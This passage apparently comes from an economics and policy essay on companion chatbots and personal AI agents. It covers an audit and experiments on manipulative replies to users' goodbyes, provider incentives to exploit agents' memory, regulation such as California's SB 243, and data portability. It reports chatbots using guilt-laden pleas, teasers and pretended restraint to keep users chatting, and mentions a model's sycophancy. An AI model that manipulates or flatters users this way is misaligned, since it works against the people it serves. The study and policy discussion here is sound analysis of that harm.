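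| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye | Carried advertising | Sold paid extras |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% | Yes | Yes |
| Talkie | 57% | Yes | Yes |
| Replika | 31% | No | Yes |
| Character.ai | 26.5% | No | Yes |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No | No |

The two worst apps carried advertising, but so did Chai, and six apps are too few to show that the source of revenue caused the difference. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, shows that a companion can let users leave without pressing them to stay. The audit also does not prove that the companies planned these replies. Users create the characters on several of the apps, and a model could learn to write clingy replies from fiction.

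The researchers then had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye. On average, people stayed another 16 seconds after a polite farewell, 42 seconds after a needy plea, and 98 seconds if the chatbot said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they went. They stayed out of curiosity or to object, and the researchers found no sign that they stayed because they enjoyed it.

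An extra minute or so is a small harm, and these people had only just started using the chatbot. Whether users would leave because of the tactic matters more for competition. In a further experiment, 1,137 people read one of these farewells and said how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to a goodbye | Extra time in the chat | Intention to leave the app, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
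| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Hint of something more to say | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Plea not to be left alone | 42 seconds | 70 |
| Pretending to hold the user back | 63 seconds | 74 |

Customers may therefore drive out the crudest tactics. But the hint kept people longest and didn't make them more inclined to leave, even though they rated it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell. In this case, users recognize the tactic but don't mind it enough to go elsewhere, so competition doesn't reward companies for avoiding it.

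### Agents that act through users' accounts

Personal agents add practical dependence to whatever attachment users feel. OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. In December 2026, OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. Meta's rival agent, Muse, had more than 10 million accounts in the United States and Canada within a month and a half, CNA reported in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Both products are too new for there to be evidence on how hard they are to leave.

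*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that agents could make most switching easier, since an agent can do the tedious work of moving a user's accounts and files. The remaining tie would be personal history that the provider doesn't let the user export. An agent that has learnt over a year which emails matter to its user and which purchases they regret has an advantage that a more capable new agent lacks.

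How the provider uses that advantage depends partly on how it earns money. Suppose each task costs 10 cents in computing. The provider keeps $14 from a subscriber who pays $20 a month and requests 60 tasks, but only $5 from one who requests 150. Like a gym, it earns the most from customers who keep paying but rarely use the service. It therefore has a reason to make leaving painful but little reason to encourage heavy use.

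If the same agent is free and advertising brings in 15 cents per task, profit rises with use, from $3 for 60 tasks to $7.50 for 150. If the provider instead takes a 3 per cent commission on purchases, it would earn $6 a month by persuading a user to spend another $200 a month. The provider then gains from creating wants, and it can use the agent's memory to identify which ones the user is likely to give in to. A provider can also have several of these incentives at once. OpenAI introduced advertisements on ChatGPT's free plan and a cheap paid one in February 2026, according to AI News Hub's *OpenAI Pulls GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and More in Major ChatGPT Model Shift* (2026).

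Hayek expected the example of other people to offset any one producer's influence. That example protects users less when one company's agent reads their messages, suggests a purchase and completes it. A provider that charged a subscription and took no commissions or advertising would lose the most direct reason to abuse that position, but it would still have an incentive to make customers feel unable to cancel.

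### Rules for companion chatbots

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to tell users that they are talking to software if a reasonable person could think otherwise. Operators also need a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. If they know that a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take steps to prevent sexually explicit content. People harmed by a violation can sue. A similar New York law, in force since November 2025, requires regular reminders for adults too.

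These laws mainly address deception and crises. Replika's users grieved even though they knew that they were talking to software. Someone who talks to a companion for an hour every evening may never see a three-hour reminder. An early version of SB 243 would have required operators to take steps against features that encourage more use, but legislators removed that provision.

Draft rules that China published in December 2025 would require emotional AI companions to let users leave easily and without obstruction. In the United States, the proposed GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats in November 2025, after several families sued it.

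There is no good evidence yet on whether any of this reduces loneliness or dependence. California's operators will start filing annual reports on suicide prevention in July 2027.

A ban on manipulative farewells would be easier to check than most design rules, because a regulator could repeat the audit of 1,200 goodbyes. It would also not override any user's choice, since it would apply only after someone had decided to leave. Hints that there is more to say would be harder to regulate, because they are sometimes useful, as when they remind the user of an appointment the next day.

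### Portable memory and old companions

European law lets people get a machine-readable copy of the personal data they have given a company. This right doesn't clearly cover what an assistant has inferred about them, which may be more useful. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) argues that stronger portability rights and common standards would weaken the hold of leading firms. Newer firms also have a commercial reason to make switching easy, and Anthropic has let some users import memories from rival assistants since 2025.

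No study has yet shown how many people switch providers because they can take their data with them. Data portability should help most with agents that run errands. With companions it could backfire, since a new provider would receive years of confidences and could use them to build the user's attachment faster.

Letting people keep the old version of a character they are attached to is the remedy with some experimental support. Longer notice and access through outside services would serve a similar purpose. But old models cost money to run, and some have faults that their users have grown fond of. Keeping GPT-4o available would have spared some people a real loss, but it would also have left them with a model known for sycophancy.
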